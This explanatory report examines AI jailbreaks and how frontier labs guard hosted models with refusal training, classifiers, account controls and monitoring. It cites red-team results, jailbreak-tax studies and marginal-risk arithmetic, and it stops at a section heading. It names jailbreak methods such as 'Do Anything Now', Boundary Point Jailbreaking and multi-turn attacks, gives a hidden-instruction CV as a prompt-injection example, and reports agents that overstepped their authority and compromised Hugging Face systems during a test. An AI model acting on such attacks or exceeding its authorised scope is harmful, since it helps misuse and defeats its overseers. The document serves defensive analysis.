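# Why frontier AI labs worry about jailbreaks: misuse risk from bypassed safeguards

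## What a jailbreak is and why it could matter

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards, the measures its developer relies on to stop it from helping with harmful tasks. The models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which reply to text with text and can also run programs and operate software for their users. Jailbreaks are about as old as the chatbots. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a briefing from the Washington think tank CNAS, when ChatGPT first appeared, users could get an answer to almost any forbidden question, whether on hacking, weapons or sex, by adding a block of text known as "Do Anything Now".

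Guarding against such prompts has since become a large job. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in the month before Claude Fable 5's release in June 2026, the company moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the model's cybersecurity safeguards. The reason for this effort is less obvious than it seems, because much of what a jailbroken model produces is harmless or available in any library.

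### How developers guard a hosted model

A hosted model runs on its developer's own computers. Users send requests and receive answers over the internet, but they never have a copy of the model, so the developer can filter the requests and answers, keep records of them, and decide who may use the model.

The first safeguard, refusal training, is built into the model itself. A model that has only learned the patterns in books, websites and code will answer requests that no company wants it to answer. Developers therefore train it further on thousands of requests that it should decline, and it learns to decline others like them. This works only in part, according to a New York Times overview that The Indian Express republished in May 2026. The model has to infer from examples which requests to decline, and CNAS points out that no model generalises perfectly, so it will misjudge some wordings.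 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that on the company's set of jailbreak tests for cyberattack requests, its flagship model GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the time and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol 59%.

Developers can protect a model with classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built two of them. The team first wrote rules for what content to allow, which permit explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but forbid content on purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then used the rules to generate example requests and answers, and the team trained both classifiers on them. One classifier checks the user's input. The other scores the answer piece by piece as the model produces it, and stops it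 if the score passes a threshold.

Checking questions and answers separately could miss harmful exchanges, because an answer can look harmless without its question. Anthropic later built a version that judges them together. To limit computation, a lightweight detector uses the model's internal activity to screen all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to more computationally demanding classifiers. The extra computation fell from 23.7% to about 1%.

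Any such filter will block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block a range of requests that are probably innocent. It calls this range a safety margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. As a result, users sometimes get refusals when they ask for help with legitimate work.

Developers often cannot tell from the text of a request whether it is harmful. A security tester who breaks into a client's network with permission needs much the same help as a criminal who breaks in without it. Anthropic notes in its account of Fable 5's cyber safeguards that the difference is who does the work and under what authority. Developers manage such dual-use tasks, which can serve legitimate or harmful ends, partly through controls on accounts. Anthropic released one underlying model under two names: Fable 5, heavily guarded,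 for the general public, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small number of trusted partners. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was trained to refuse a broader range of risky requests from users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk.

The last safeguard is monitoring, in which developers look for suspicious patterns in past use and ban the accounts behind them. For Fable 5, Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks after they happen, a policy with "real costs" in its dealings with customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Anthropic discovered through monitoring that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to try to break into roughly 30 companies and government agencies, according to an article in The Indian Express. Experts cited in the article doubt the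 method because companies have to watch an enormous volume of activity and do not want to ban honest customers.

A jailbreak defeats refusal training and classifiers, the safeguards that act on the words of an exchange, but it doesn't lift the limits on an account or erase the records. "Bypassing one doesn't bypass the others," said an Anthropic spokesperson quoted in The Indian Express. How much the remaining safeguards help depends on what the attacker wants. An intrusion into a computer network can take days, and the developer may ban the account halfway through. But someone who only wanted a piece of information already has it by the time anybody reads the log.

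### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Jailbreaks differ greatly in how much they unblock. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one or a few specific behaviours, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a whole class of harmful requests. Anthropic adds a milder category, the minor jailbreak, which gets past the classifier only within its safety margin, where the output would normally be blocked but is very unlikely to be dangerous.

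Sharma and colleagues explain why universal jailbreaks are especially worrying by considering a novice who wants to produce a chemical or biological weapon. The process takes many steps, and a person without training cannot tell a wrong instruction from a right one. To raise a novice to something like expert level, a model would have to be reliable, help with the vast majority of the questions that come up, and give specific detail where a general account would not do. A narrow jailbreak helps the novice with one step but leaves them stuck at the next. A universal jailbreak meets all these conditions, and in effect turns the guarded model into one with no safeguards. To test for universal jailbreaks, the researchers asked outside red-teamers, people with permission to attack the system, to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and paid them according to how many they got answered.

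This reasoning assumes that causing harm takes many steps, but in cybersecurity it sometimes takes only one. A narrow jailbreak is usually minor, but it can be serious in such cases. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks lets assessors raise the rating of a narrow technique if a single output is harmful enough, such as one that reveals a new, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software.

People use the word "jailbreak" loosely. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) classified more than 2 million recorded chatbot conversations and found 36,288 successful jailbreaks, which it defined as conversations where automatic scoring rated both the user and the model as toxic. A user who swore at a chatbot and got sworn at in return would probably count. Developers use the word much more narrowly.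 Anthropic doesn't try to stop people from extracting Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and publishes these prompts itself. When a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, the company replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. A claim to have jailbroken a model therefore means little unless we know what the model produced.

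### Failures that resemble a jailbreak

In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas in prompt injection a third party plants instructions in text that the model will read while working for someone else. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. An applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may comply because it has no firm boundary between its instructions and the material it is assessing. Willison (2024), a software developer and blogger, complained that people keep saying "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. The confusion matters because training a model to refuse dangerous subjects does little against the applicant, whose hidden instruction doesn't involve one. David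 C recommends limiting what the system can do once somebody has tricked it.

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and they determine how it behaves. An attacker who has the weights can remove the model's refusals without a clever prompt, by training it a little further, which is called fine-tuning. Open-weight models are exposed to this because anyone can download, run and alter them. Noam Schwartz, who heads the AI security company Alice, said in The Indian Express that this was very complicated a year earlier, and "now you can just do it from your phone".

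Someone who stole a hosted model's weights would be in the same position, because the classifiers, account controls and monitoring would stay on the developer's servers. The defence against theft is conventional computer security. For example, OpenAI lists encrypting checkpoints, the saved copies of a model, among the steps it took to secure Astra and similar models.

AI models can also cause harm without a malicious user. An agent, which is a model that works through a task on its own using software tools, may overstep its authority. This happened when OpenAI agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking ability. Even a perfect defence against jailbreaks would not solve this problem. OpenAI treats misuse and unauthorised action as separate pathways to severe harm. To address the second, it trains the model to stay within its authorised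 scope and runs monitors that check the model's reasoning and actions and can halt a task.

### The argument in six premises

Developers do not publish their case for worrying about jailbreaks as a numbered argument. Put together from what they write about their safeguards, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The model can help someone do serious harm.
2. People can bypass its safeguards.
3. The bypassed model keeps its ability.
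4. That ability exceeds what the attacker could get elsewhere.
5. Someone would use it to do harm.
6. The developer bears part of the cost.

A bypass adds to the danger only if premises 1 to 5 all hold. If several are doubtful, the chance that all five hold is lower than the chance that each one holds on its own.

There is at least some evidence on each premise. Premise 1 has direct support from OpenAI, which judges that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. On bypassing safeguards, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that attackers still succeed at a high rate despite progress in defence, although the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) from the research group FAR.AI found large differences between providers and between subjects. Premise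 3 is less certain. Anthropic found that some jailbreaks cut a model's score on a test of PhD-level science from 74% to as low as 32%, while others did less damage. Premise 4 depends on uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with a baseline of search engines, books, experts and other models. The state-sponsored hackers' use of Claude is relevant to premise 5, at least for cyberattacks.

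Premise 6 differs from the others because a bypass may harm the developer even if it adds almost no danger. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on Fable 5 after learning of a reported bypass, and Anthropic shut the model off for all users for more than two weeks. According to Anthropic, weaker models could do everything the bypass had exposed.

Two examples show how the premises can hold or fail depending on the request. Suppose first that a chatbot refuses to write a vicious insult about a classmate. A jailbreak will probably not take long to find. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the work of the UK AI Security Institute's testing team, Davies reported that his colleagues needed about 10 minutes to unblock harmful categories other than biological misuse on one model. The jailbroken model would still be capable enough, since even a much weaker one can write an insult, and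 plenty of people would use it. But the insult, though unkind, is not serious harm in the sense of premise 1. Premise 4 also fails, because the user could have written the insult unaided. The argument therefore fails for this request, even though the jailbreak works and may embarrass the developer.

A person without scientific training might instead want help, from start to finish, with producing a dangerous pathogen. The potential harm is enormous. The bypass is harder because developers concentrate their defences here. Davies's team needed about five hours to bypass the same model's safeguards against biological misuse. That difficulty would hinder an amateur but do little to stop a skilled and patient attacker, and others can copy a technique once one person finds it. Any loss of ability matters far more than it did for the insult, since a novice cannot spot the errors that a degraded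 model introduces. Few people would want to attempt this. Experiments are needed to determine whether the model would take them meaningfully further than the baseline, and the argument depends largely on the answer.

The subject of a request also does not by itself determine whether a jailbreak matters. A jailbreak that gets a model to repeat what a microbiology textbook says about a pathogen fails at premise 4, as the insult did, even if the transcript looks alarming.

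## How hard safeguards are to bypass, and how much ability survives

Premise 2 is almost certainly true if it means only that somebody can get past a model's safeguards. Davies said in his talk that his team had broken every model it had tested. The argument depends more on how much time, money and skill a bypass takes, because that determines how many people could manage one. Several groups tried to measure this in 2026, and their results appear to conflict. One test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced no universal jailbreaks, but in another a team of experts found one within six hours.

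### What the testers found

The best result for defenders is Anthropic's, from January 2026. According to CNAS, red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the company's defences and made 198,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak, though they found narrower ones. That is about 116 attempts an hour, so most were probably quick or automated. The result is therefore good evidence that the defences withstand persistence, but weaker evidence that they would withstand one skilled attacker with a new idea.

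In April the UK AI Security Institute tested how well GPT-5.5's safeguards blocked help with cyberattacks. Its expert red-teamers found a universal jailbreak that drew prohibited content from the model on every malicious query OpenAI supplied, including when the model worked as an agent over many turns, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes.

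The institute later tested GPT-5.6 Sol over several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round, often within hours. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) adds that some of these worked on long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. Unlike a real attacker, the testers could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor, the exact wording of its policy, and the classifiers' verdict on each exchange as it happened. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks the testers reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

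OpenAI was also running its own automated search for universal jailbreaks, which used over 700,000 hours of chip time. With the safeguards running, an attacker using the best jailbreak it found could at first complete 10% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. That fell to zero after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. A developer can therefore completely block one jailbreak and still have other weaknesses that a different team will find.

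For the *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI measured the difficulty of bypassing safeguards in money. Its researchers combined 67 components of known jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, into 1,500 attacks. They generated 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together the other 500. The test set had 360 harmful requests, divided equally among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Testing every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers tried each attack on a few requests and ran only the promising attacks on the full set. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one subject.

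FAR.AI's random search found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but it found 63 for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an average cost of about $58 and $278 each. For cyber requests alone, the cost for Grok was $24, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Finding none in 1,000 random tries shows that universal jailbreaks are rare for the first two models, but not that none exist. FAR.AI could therefore estimate only a minimum cost for those models. If a universal jailbreak exists, an attacker would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find it this way. All these figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for guessing what a criminal would pay.

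Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming contests, measures how often a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In November 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put that rate at 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and at 5.7% and 6.2% on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. In that month's contest, the rates for 24 models ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

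### Why the results disagree

GPT-5.5 is the clearest case because it passed FAR.AI's test, yet the UK institute bypassed its safeguards. FAR.AI ran a fixed list of attacks. It left out methods that revise an attack in response to what the model does, because they would have been too expensive to run across so many combinations, though it acknowledges that they can be particularly effective against the most robust models. Experts trying to bypass safeguards will revise their attacks constantly. GPT-5.6 Sol also passed FAR.AI's test, and the institute bypassed its safeguards too. CNAS reports that the institute found a jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours. FAR.AI rightly calls its test a minimal standard, since passing shows only that a model resists the kind of attacks many people could assemble. Failing it is strong evidence that a model's safeguards are weak.

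Skill makes a large difference even when attackers have the same materials. Of FAR.AI's random combinations, 6.3% were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 1.8% were for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among the combinations the red-teamer chose, the shares were 77% and 46%. Skill also varies widely among people who enter public contests. Of the 4,508 red-teamers in Gray Swan's totals, only 1,179, about a quarter, broke anything.

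The institute's testing hours are a poor guide to how long an outsider would take, because its testers could watch the safeguards at work. Unlike authorised testers, an outsider also risks a ban, and one who needs hundreds of attempts may lose access before any succeeds. The institute's times therefore probably make a bypass look easier than it would be for an equally skilled criminal, though nobody has published an estimate of the difference.

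A model's break rate also depends on whether the attacker sends a single message or continues over several turns. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compares the two kinds of attack across 15 models. Claude Opus 4.5's break rate rose from 2.19% with a single message to 11.16% over several turns, and GPT-5.4's rose from 2.74% to 24.68%. The rate fell for three Amazon models. A ranking of models by single-message attacks would therefore not hold for longer conversations.

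These tests also define success differently. The institute's GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked on every query in OpenAI's set, and FAR.AI required success on 75% of a subject. Gray Swan's percentages count single breaks, which are much easier to achieve than a universal jailbreak. They still look tiny because they are rates per attempt, but attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, somebody who made 50 attempts would have about an even chance of at least one break. Real attempts are not independent, since some people learn from their failures and others repeat them, but a low rate per attempt does not mean that a model is hard to break once.

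Allowing for these differences, the results are fairly consistent. An amateur who copies attacks from the internet will probably fail to find a universal jailbreak for the best-defended models, while experts can find one for cyber requests in hours or days. For some other flagship models, an amateur needs a few hundred dollars and decent tools. The recent expert results mostly concern cyberattacks, so they don't show how long the same team would now need to break the biological safeguards.

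### Why capable models are not automatically harder to break

Davies's team broke one model in about 10 minutes, using a public attack the team already knew, but needed over seven hours to break another released six months later. He credits this roughly 40-fold gain to targeted work by the companies, such as separate classifiers and additional training. When he entered the field, people thought greater intelligence might be enough, because a more intelligent model should be better at recognising attempts to trick it. He has not seen evidence that this is the main cause of improvement. In a contest he and his colleagues ran with Gray Swan, models that scored higher on a science benchmark tended to be a bit more robust, but the differences were much smaller than the gain between those two models.

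Later models fit his account. FAR.AI's random search found more universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 than for the older Grok 4.3. The red-teamer's attacks had produced ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, so robustness can improve in one subject while stagnating or declining in others. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most capable model OpenAI had deployed when it was released. OpenAI tested it without the full set of production safeguards and found that it resisted jailbreaks about as well as its recent predecessors. On OpenAI's set of severe biological requests, Sol gave a safe response 94.3% of the time, slightly below GPT-5.5's 95.8%.

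Capability can help a model resist jailbreaks. FAR.AI says that models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer before answering, because they have more opportunity to notice something suspicious. Cisco found that Grok 4.1 Fast's break rate over several turns was 45 points lower with reasoning mode on. But capability can also help the attacker, because a strong model can follow a convoluted jailbreak that a weak one may fail to understand, and then give a competent answer. That competent answer depends on premise 3, that the bypassed model keeps its ability.

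### The jailbreak tax

A jailbreak can get past every safeguard and still produce a useless answer. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the study of this problem to two earlier papers. The StrongREJECT paper (Souly and colleagues, 2024) graded jailbroken answers on how specific and convincing they were, not just on whether the model had refused. It found that many published attacks produced answers that complied in form but were worse than the model's answers to innocent prompts. Nikolić and colleagues (2025) named this loss the jailbreak tax. They tested eight attacks on versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, using mathematics and biology questions, and found taxes ranging from almost nothing to over 90%.

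The tax is the percentage drop from the model's accuracy without a jailbreak:

jailbreak tax = 1 − (accuracy with the jailbreak ÷ accuracy without it)

Without a jailbreak, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, correctly answered 64.6% of GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult graduate-level science questions. Its accuracy averaged 39.1% across the 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tried. That is a drop of 25.5 percentage points and a jailbreak tax, or share of the original accuracy lost, of 39.5%. By the same definition, the fall from 74% to 32% in Anthropic's earlier test was a tax of 57%.

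Zhu and colleagues tested whether the tax persists in stronger models. Their 28 jailbreaks came from published research, Anthropic's bug bounty (which pays outsiders to report weaknesses), and expert red-teamers at organisations such as the British and American government institutes. They tried these on five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and also ran Opus 4.6 at its maximum reasoning effort. For each jailbreak, they asked the question in ten ways and kept the best score, assuming an attacker would do the same. They chose the score without a jailbreak the same way.

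The models answered multiple-choice questions from five benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, WMDP Bio (mostly recall of biology), a text-only version of a virology test (VCT), ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures), and CloningScenarios (multi-step work with DNA). On average across the five, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy and Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost 7.7%. The table gives accuracy without a jailbreak, average accuracy with one, and the resulting tax.

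| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5 | Tax | Opus 4.6, maximum effort | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 64.6% → 39.1% | 39.5% | 92.4% → 87.3% | 5.5% |
| WMDP Bio | 82.2% → 55.1% | 33.0% | 89.9% → 87.8% | 2.3% |
| VCT (text only) | 47.9% → 32.7% | 31.7% | 71.9% → 67.4% | 6.3% |
| ProtocolQA | 53.7% → 37.5% | 30.2% | 66.7% → 66.7% | 0% |
| CloningScenarios | 57.6% → 39.7% | 31.1% | 97.0% → 73.2% | 24.5% |

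The average for Opus combines very small losses on four of the benchmarks with a loss of about a quarter on CloningScenarios. FAR.AI cites this study as indicating that the tax "disappears as model capabilities increase", which is too strong, at least for tasks like these. Still, the jailbroken Opus scored higher on all five benchmarks than Sonnet 4.5, a mid-range model, did without a jailbreak. This matters because attackers care about the ability that remains, and a strong model can lose some ability and still be more capable than an intact weaker one.

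The models seem to differ mainly because Haiku often could not work out what the jailbroken question was asking, while Opus usually could. Jailbreaks that added more text to the request reduced performance more.

Jailbreaks reduced performance more on tasks that depend on reasoning than on tasks that depend on recall. To judge how much reasoning a benchmark needs, Zhu and colleagues measured how much the models improved, without a jailbreak, when they reasoned before answering. The gain was about 1 point on WMDP Bio and 25 points on GPQA Diamond. Averaged over all the models, the tax was 12.0% on WMDP Bio and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond. They call the pattern only suggestive, since they tested just five benchmarks, which also differ in topic and length. If it holds, jailbreaks mainly degrade the help that is hardest to get elsewhere, because an attacker can look up a fact far more easily than a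 solution to an unfamiliar problem.

### The jailbreaks that an attacker would choose

Averages over the 28 jailbreaks can also mislead because most of them do not get past Anthropic's current classifiers, and an attacker needs one that does. The researchers sent 25 harmful biology prompts through each jailbreak, counted how many the newest classifier failed to block, and compared that count with the jailbreak's tax. Several jailbreaks evaded the classifier fairly often but reduced the model's ability by about a third. Only one combined high evasion with a low tax on all three models that the classifiers protect.

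Boundary Point Jailbreaking is an automated attack that the UK AI Security Institute developed in February 2026, the month after Anthropic announced that no universal jailbreaks had been found. It got between 92% and 100% of the prompts past the classifier and reduced each model's accuracy by less than 5%. For Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, the loss was about 2%. More evasive versions of the attack did not degrade the answers more, so a developer cannot count on a trade-off between evasion and answer quality. The evasion rates are rough because there were only 25 prompts (92% is 23 of them), but they are high enough that the exact value hardly matters.

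One weakness of the study is that its questions were harmless, and Zhu and colleagues assume that jailbreaks would reduce accuracy by a similar amount on harmful ones. Choosing from listed answers is also easier than producing a procedure from nothing, and a real attacker has no such list. In some question formats, the model received the list in plain text, outside the jailbreak. Correct guesses also hide part of the loss, because blind guessing scores about 25% on a four-option test such as GPQA Diamond. Counting only the marks above that level widens the gap between the models, raising Haiku's loss from 39.5% to about 64% and Opus's from 5.5% to under 8%.

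All four authors work for Anthropic, and they tested only Anthropic's models. They withheld the full text of the jailbreaks for good reason, but this makes the work hard for outsiders to repeat. The results are inconvenient for Anthropic, though, because they include an attack that bypassed its own classifiers almost every time.

### Long tasks

OpenAI thinks that useful help with cyberattacks takes dozens to hundreds of turns with a model, and that an attacker who needed a separate jailbreak for each turn would face rapidly rising costs and worsening performance. For example, if each of 100 turns had a 95% chance of getting past the safeguards, and a single failure ended the attempt, fewer than 1 attempt in 100 would finish. OpenAI therefore worries less about narrow jailbreaks in cybersecurity than about universal ones.

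Zhu and colleagues made a preliminary attempt to test whether universal jailbreaks preserve a model's ability over long tasks. They gave a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training 30 open-ended biology research tasks, which it had to complete by using tools and delegating work to copies of itself. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. Under nine jailbreaks, it lost an average of 40% of that score, with losses ranging from 1.7% to 75.6%. On multiple-choice tests, the same model lost 8% to 15%. Boundary Point Jailbreaking did considerably worse here than on single questions, apparently because the attack text interfered with the task instructions, which an attacker might be able to fix. The researchers had adapted the jailbreaks to this setting themselves with only partial success, and a real monitor would have flagged much of what the model wrote. These were first attempts, so better adaptations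 could reduce the 40% average loss.

By contrast, OpenAI found almost no loss of ability on CyberGym. With blocking turned off to measure ability alone, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.0% of the tasks with the best universal jailbreak OpenAI had found and 83.6% without it. That is a tax of 0.7%, on tasks that can involve hundreds of tool calls. The UK institute's jailbreaks also appeared to preserve the model's abilities on public cyberattack benchmarks. The tests differ in subject and model, so they do not show that cyber tasks are inherently less subject to the tax than biological ones. But an attacker with a choice of jailbreaks will use the best one, as OpenAI did after a very large search, whereas the 40% is an average over nine jailbreaks.

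A safety case is a structured argument that a model's risk is acceptable. As part of it, developers sometimes have to argue that an attacker who bypassed the safeguards would gain little. Zhu and colleagues advise them not to rely on the jailbreak tax, the loss of ability that a jailbreak can cause, unless they have measured it for the particular model, jailbreak and task.

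## What a bypass adds to information anyone can find

A jailbroken model, however capable, adds no danger if the attacker could have done just as well without it. People who think the worry about jailbreaks is exaggerated usually argue this, since chatbots learned most of what they know from public text and a person who is refused an answer can look it up. Whether that makes refusals pointless depends on what the model is being compared with, which both sides often leave vague.

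### Uplift, baseline and marginal risk

Uplift is a person's improvement over a baseline of what they could do with search engines, books, experts and other models. It may be a greater chance of success, less time spent, or a more destructive result. A claim about uplift means little without a specified person, task and baseline. For example, an answer that saves a novice from a mistake may be useless to a chemist who would never have made it.

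Marginal risk is the expected harm that a bypass adds to the baseline. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* to ask how much open-weight models increase the risk from deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. Language models can give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, for example, but the public internet can too. A test that only checks the model's accuracy therefore cannot show whether the model made anyone less safe.

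Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for analysing misuse. The analyst first identifies the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have, then works out how much risk already exists and what defences society has against it. After that, the analyst looks for evidence of marginal risk, considers how easily defences could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. They checked seven published analyses against these steps and found six incomplete. They conclude that none of the six established an increase in risk on its own, but not that the six were wrong.

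Someone without a jailbreak can still use the guarded model, which will answer ordinary questions about chemistry, electronics or maps. The marginal risk of a jailbreak therefore comes only from the help that the guarded model would have withheld. If a chatbot gave a plotter ten useful answers and would have given nine of them without the jailbreak, the jailbreak added one. The plot may have depended on that answer, or the answer may have been trivial, so you can't measure how much the jailbreak mattered by counting answers.

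Marginal risk can be written as a formula:

added harm = (attempts × chance of success × harm per success) with the bypass − (attempts × chance of success × harm per success) without it

A bypass could change any of the three terms by encouraging more people to try, helping more of them succeed, or making each success more harmful. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) uses the same terms to estimate how wars between smaller powers might affect catastrophic terrorism, partly through AI-assisted planning. It says the chance of success is likely to increase, but is less confident about the number of attempts and the severity. These are judgements rather than measurements, and the paper says the true effect could be lower or much higher, especially for biological attacks.

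### The same uplift in a small and a large attack

Suppose, to use an invented number, that a bypass makes any attack one and a half times as likely to succeed and changes nothing else.

| | Small attack | Mass-casualty attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 20 | 2 |
| Chance of success without the bypass | 10% | 0.1% |
| Chance of success with the bypass | 15% | 0.15% |
| Deaths per success | 1 | 1,000,000 |
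| Expected deaths per year without the bypass | 2 | 2,000 |
| Expected deaths per year with the bypass | 3 | 3,000 |
| Added deaths per year | 1 | 1,000 |

The relative uplift is the same in both columns. In absolute terms, the bypass raises the chance of success by five percentage points for the small attack and only 0.05 points for the large one, but it adds a thousand times as many expected deaths there. This is roughly why developers work so hard to block help with biological weapons, which hardly anyone tries to make, and tolerate more harmful help getting through on subjects where misuse is common.

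This also explains why the absence of past attacks is weak evidence about rare disasters. On these numbers, a mass-casualty attack succeeds about once in 500 years without the bypass and once in 333 years with it. Nobody could detect that difference by counting attacks over a decade, even though it averages a thousand additional deaths a year.

The result depends heavily on the chance of success without the bypass, and for the worst attacks any estimate of that chance is close to a guess. If it were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the same uplift would add one expected death a year, as many as for the small attack. So two people can agree about how much a model helps and still disagree by a factor of a thousand about how many expected deaths that help adds.

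### The argument from freely available information

Sceptics argue that a chatbot's refusal to give dangerous information prevents little, because the information a jailbreak would release is already public and a lack of information is not what stops attackers anyway.

Both premises have respectable support. Kapoor and colleagues cite two 2024 studies which found that language models didn't significantly increase access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet. They add that information may not be a major barrier to such attacks, and that measures at later stages might do more good. The models in those studies are now far behind the best, and researchers have since run laboratory trials with newer ones, but the point that information may not be a major barrier doesn't depend on the model's age. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally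 Change Terrorist Threats* argues from history that terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt, and that many of the threats people anticipate from AI remain hypothetical. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects extremists to exploit AI opportunistically as it spreads through everyday software, with "cumulative rather than revolutionary" results.

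AI companies also use the argument when someone accuses their own product, yet they spend heavily on refusals. The two positions can be consistent, because the argument's premises could hold for a crude explosive but not for an engineered pathogen.

#### Public information still takes work

Even when information is public, a particular person may not find it, recognise which version is right, or fit it together with everything else the task requires. A model can select from the public material, combine it into one plan, and adapt the plan to the user's tools and budget. It can also examine a failed attempt and suggest what to change, which a book cannot do. This is perhaps the largest difference between looking something up and having an adviser.

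Kapoor and colleagues describe a case in which such convenience clearly mattered. People could make fake sexual images of others with Photoshop long before generative AI, but it took skill. Open image models could be adapted to produce images of a specific person, and once somebody had shared the adapted model, people with no skill could use it. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable and the available defences poor. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws low at the time, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models, but models have improved enormously at that task since 2024.

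The image case shows that prior availability doesn't guarantee low marginal risk. Attacks may not follow the same pattern, because someone still has to carry out an attack plan in the physical world, whereas an image is finished when the software produces it.

#### When information is the obstacle and when it isn't

To succeed, an attacker has to get the plan right, obtain the materials, avoid the police and carry the plan out. As a rough model, suppose these steps are independent and better information improves only the first. The overall chance of success is then the product of the chances at each step. If half of all attackers would get the plan right unaided and a chatbot raises that to three quarters, the overall chance of success rises by 50%, however difficult the other steps are. If nine in ten would get it right unaided, even perfect advice would raise the overall chance by at most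 about 11%.

The claim that information isn't what stops attackers is therefore ambiguous. It may mean that other steps are harder, which is often true but doesn't change the relative uplift. Or it may mean that nearly everyone who tries already knows enough, which would make the uplift small. The sceptics' argument depends on the second meaning, which is true of some attacks but not others. A person planning to drive a car into a crowd needs almost no knowledge, but someone trying to make a biological weapon may fail for lack of technique long before the police get involved.

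A model can also help after the planning stage. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* cites a CNAS warning that help with failed experiments could let non-state groups acquire biological agents faster. Such help replaces some of the skill that people usually gain from practice or a teacher, and sceptics often mean this skill when they say that information is not enough.

#### People who would not have tried

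The first term in the formula is the number of attempts, which a chatbot could increase. Someone who has idly imagined an attack may give up after a few evenings of confusing search results, but carry on if a chatbot turns the idea into a plan. In the invented example, one additional attempt at a mass-casualty attack each year, with the same improved chance of success, would raise the added deaths from 1,000 to 2,500. Because the terms multiply, encouraging more attempts would also increase the deaths added by every other kind of uplift.

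There is little evidence on whether a model's encouragement makes people more likely to attempt an attack. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* describes how Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit, gave more than 130 models hundreds of requests that a plotter might make. A small Llama model from Meta refused to help with an attack. A version of the same model with its refusals removed replied, "I'm glad you're giving me advance notice!" and gave 18 points of advice. That tone might strengthen someone's resolve, but the researchers did not measure this, and nobody has compared how many people attempt an attack after a refusal and after an enthusiastic answer. Running that experiment would be unethical, so the best evidence will probably come from the chat records of people who were arrested.

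A bypass might also change which attack a person attempts. A committed attacker who would otherwise have used a knife might try something more ambitious. If that plan is more likely to fail, fewer people could die, so such a change does not necessarily increase the danger.

#### A chatbot keeps records

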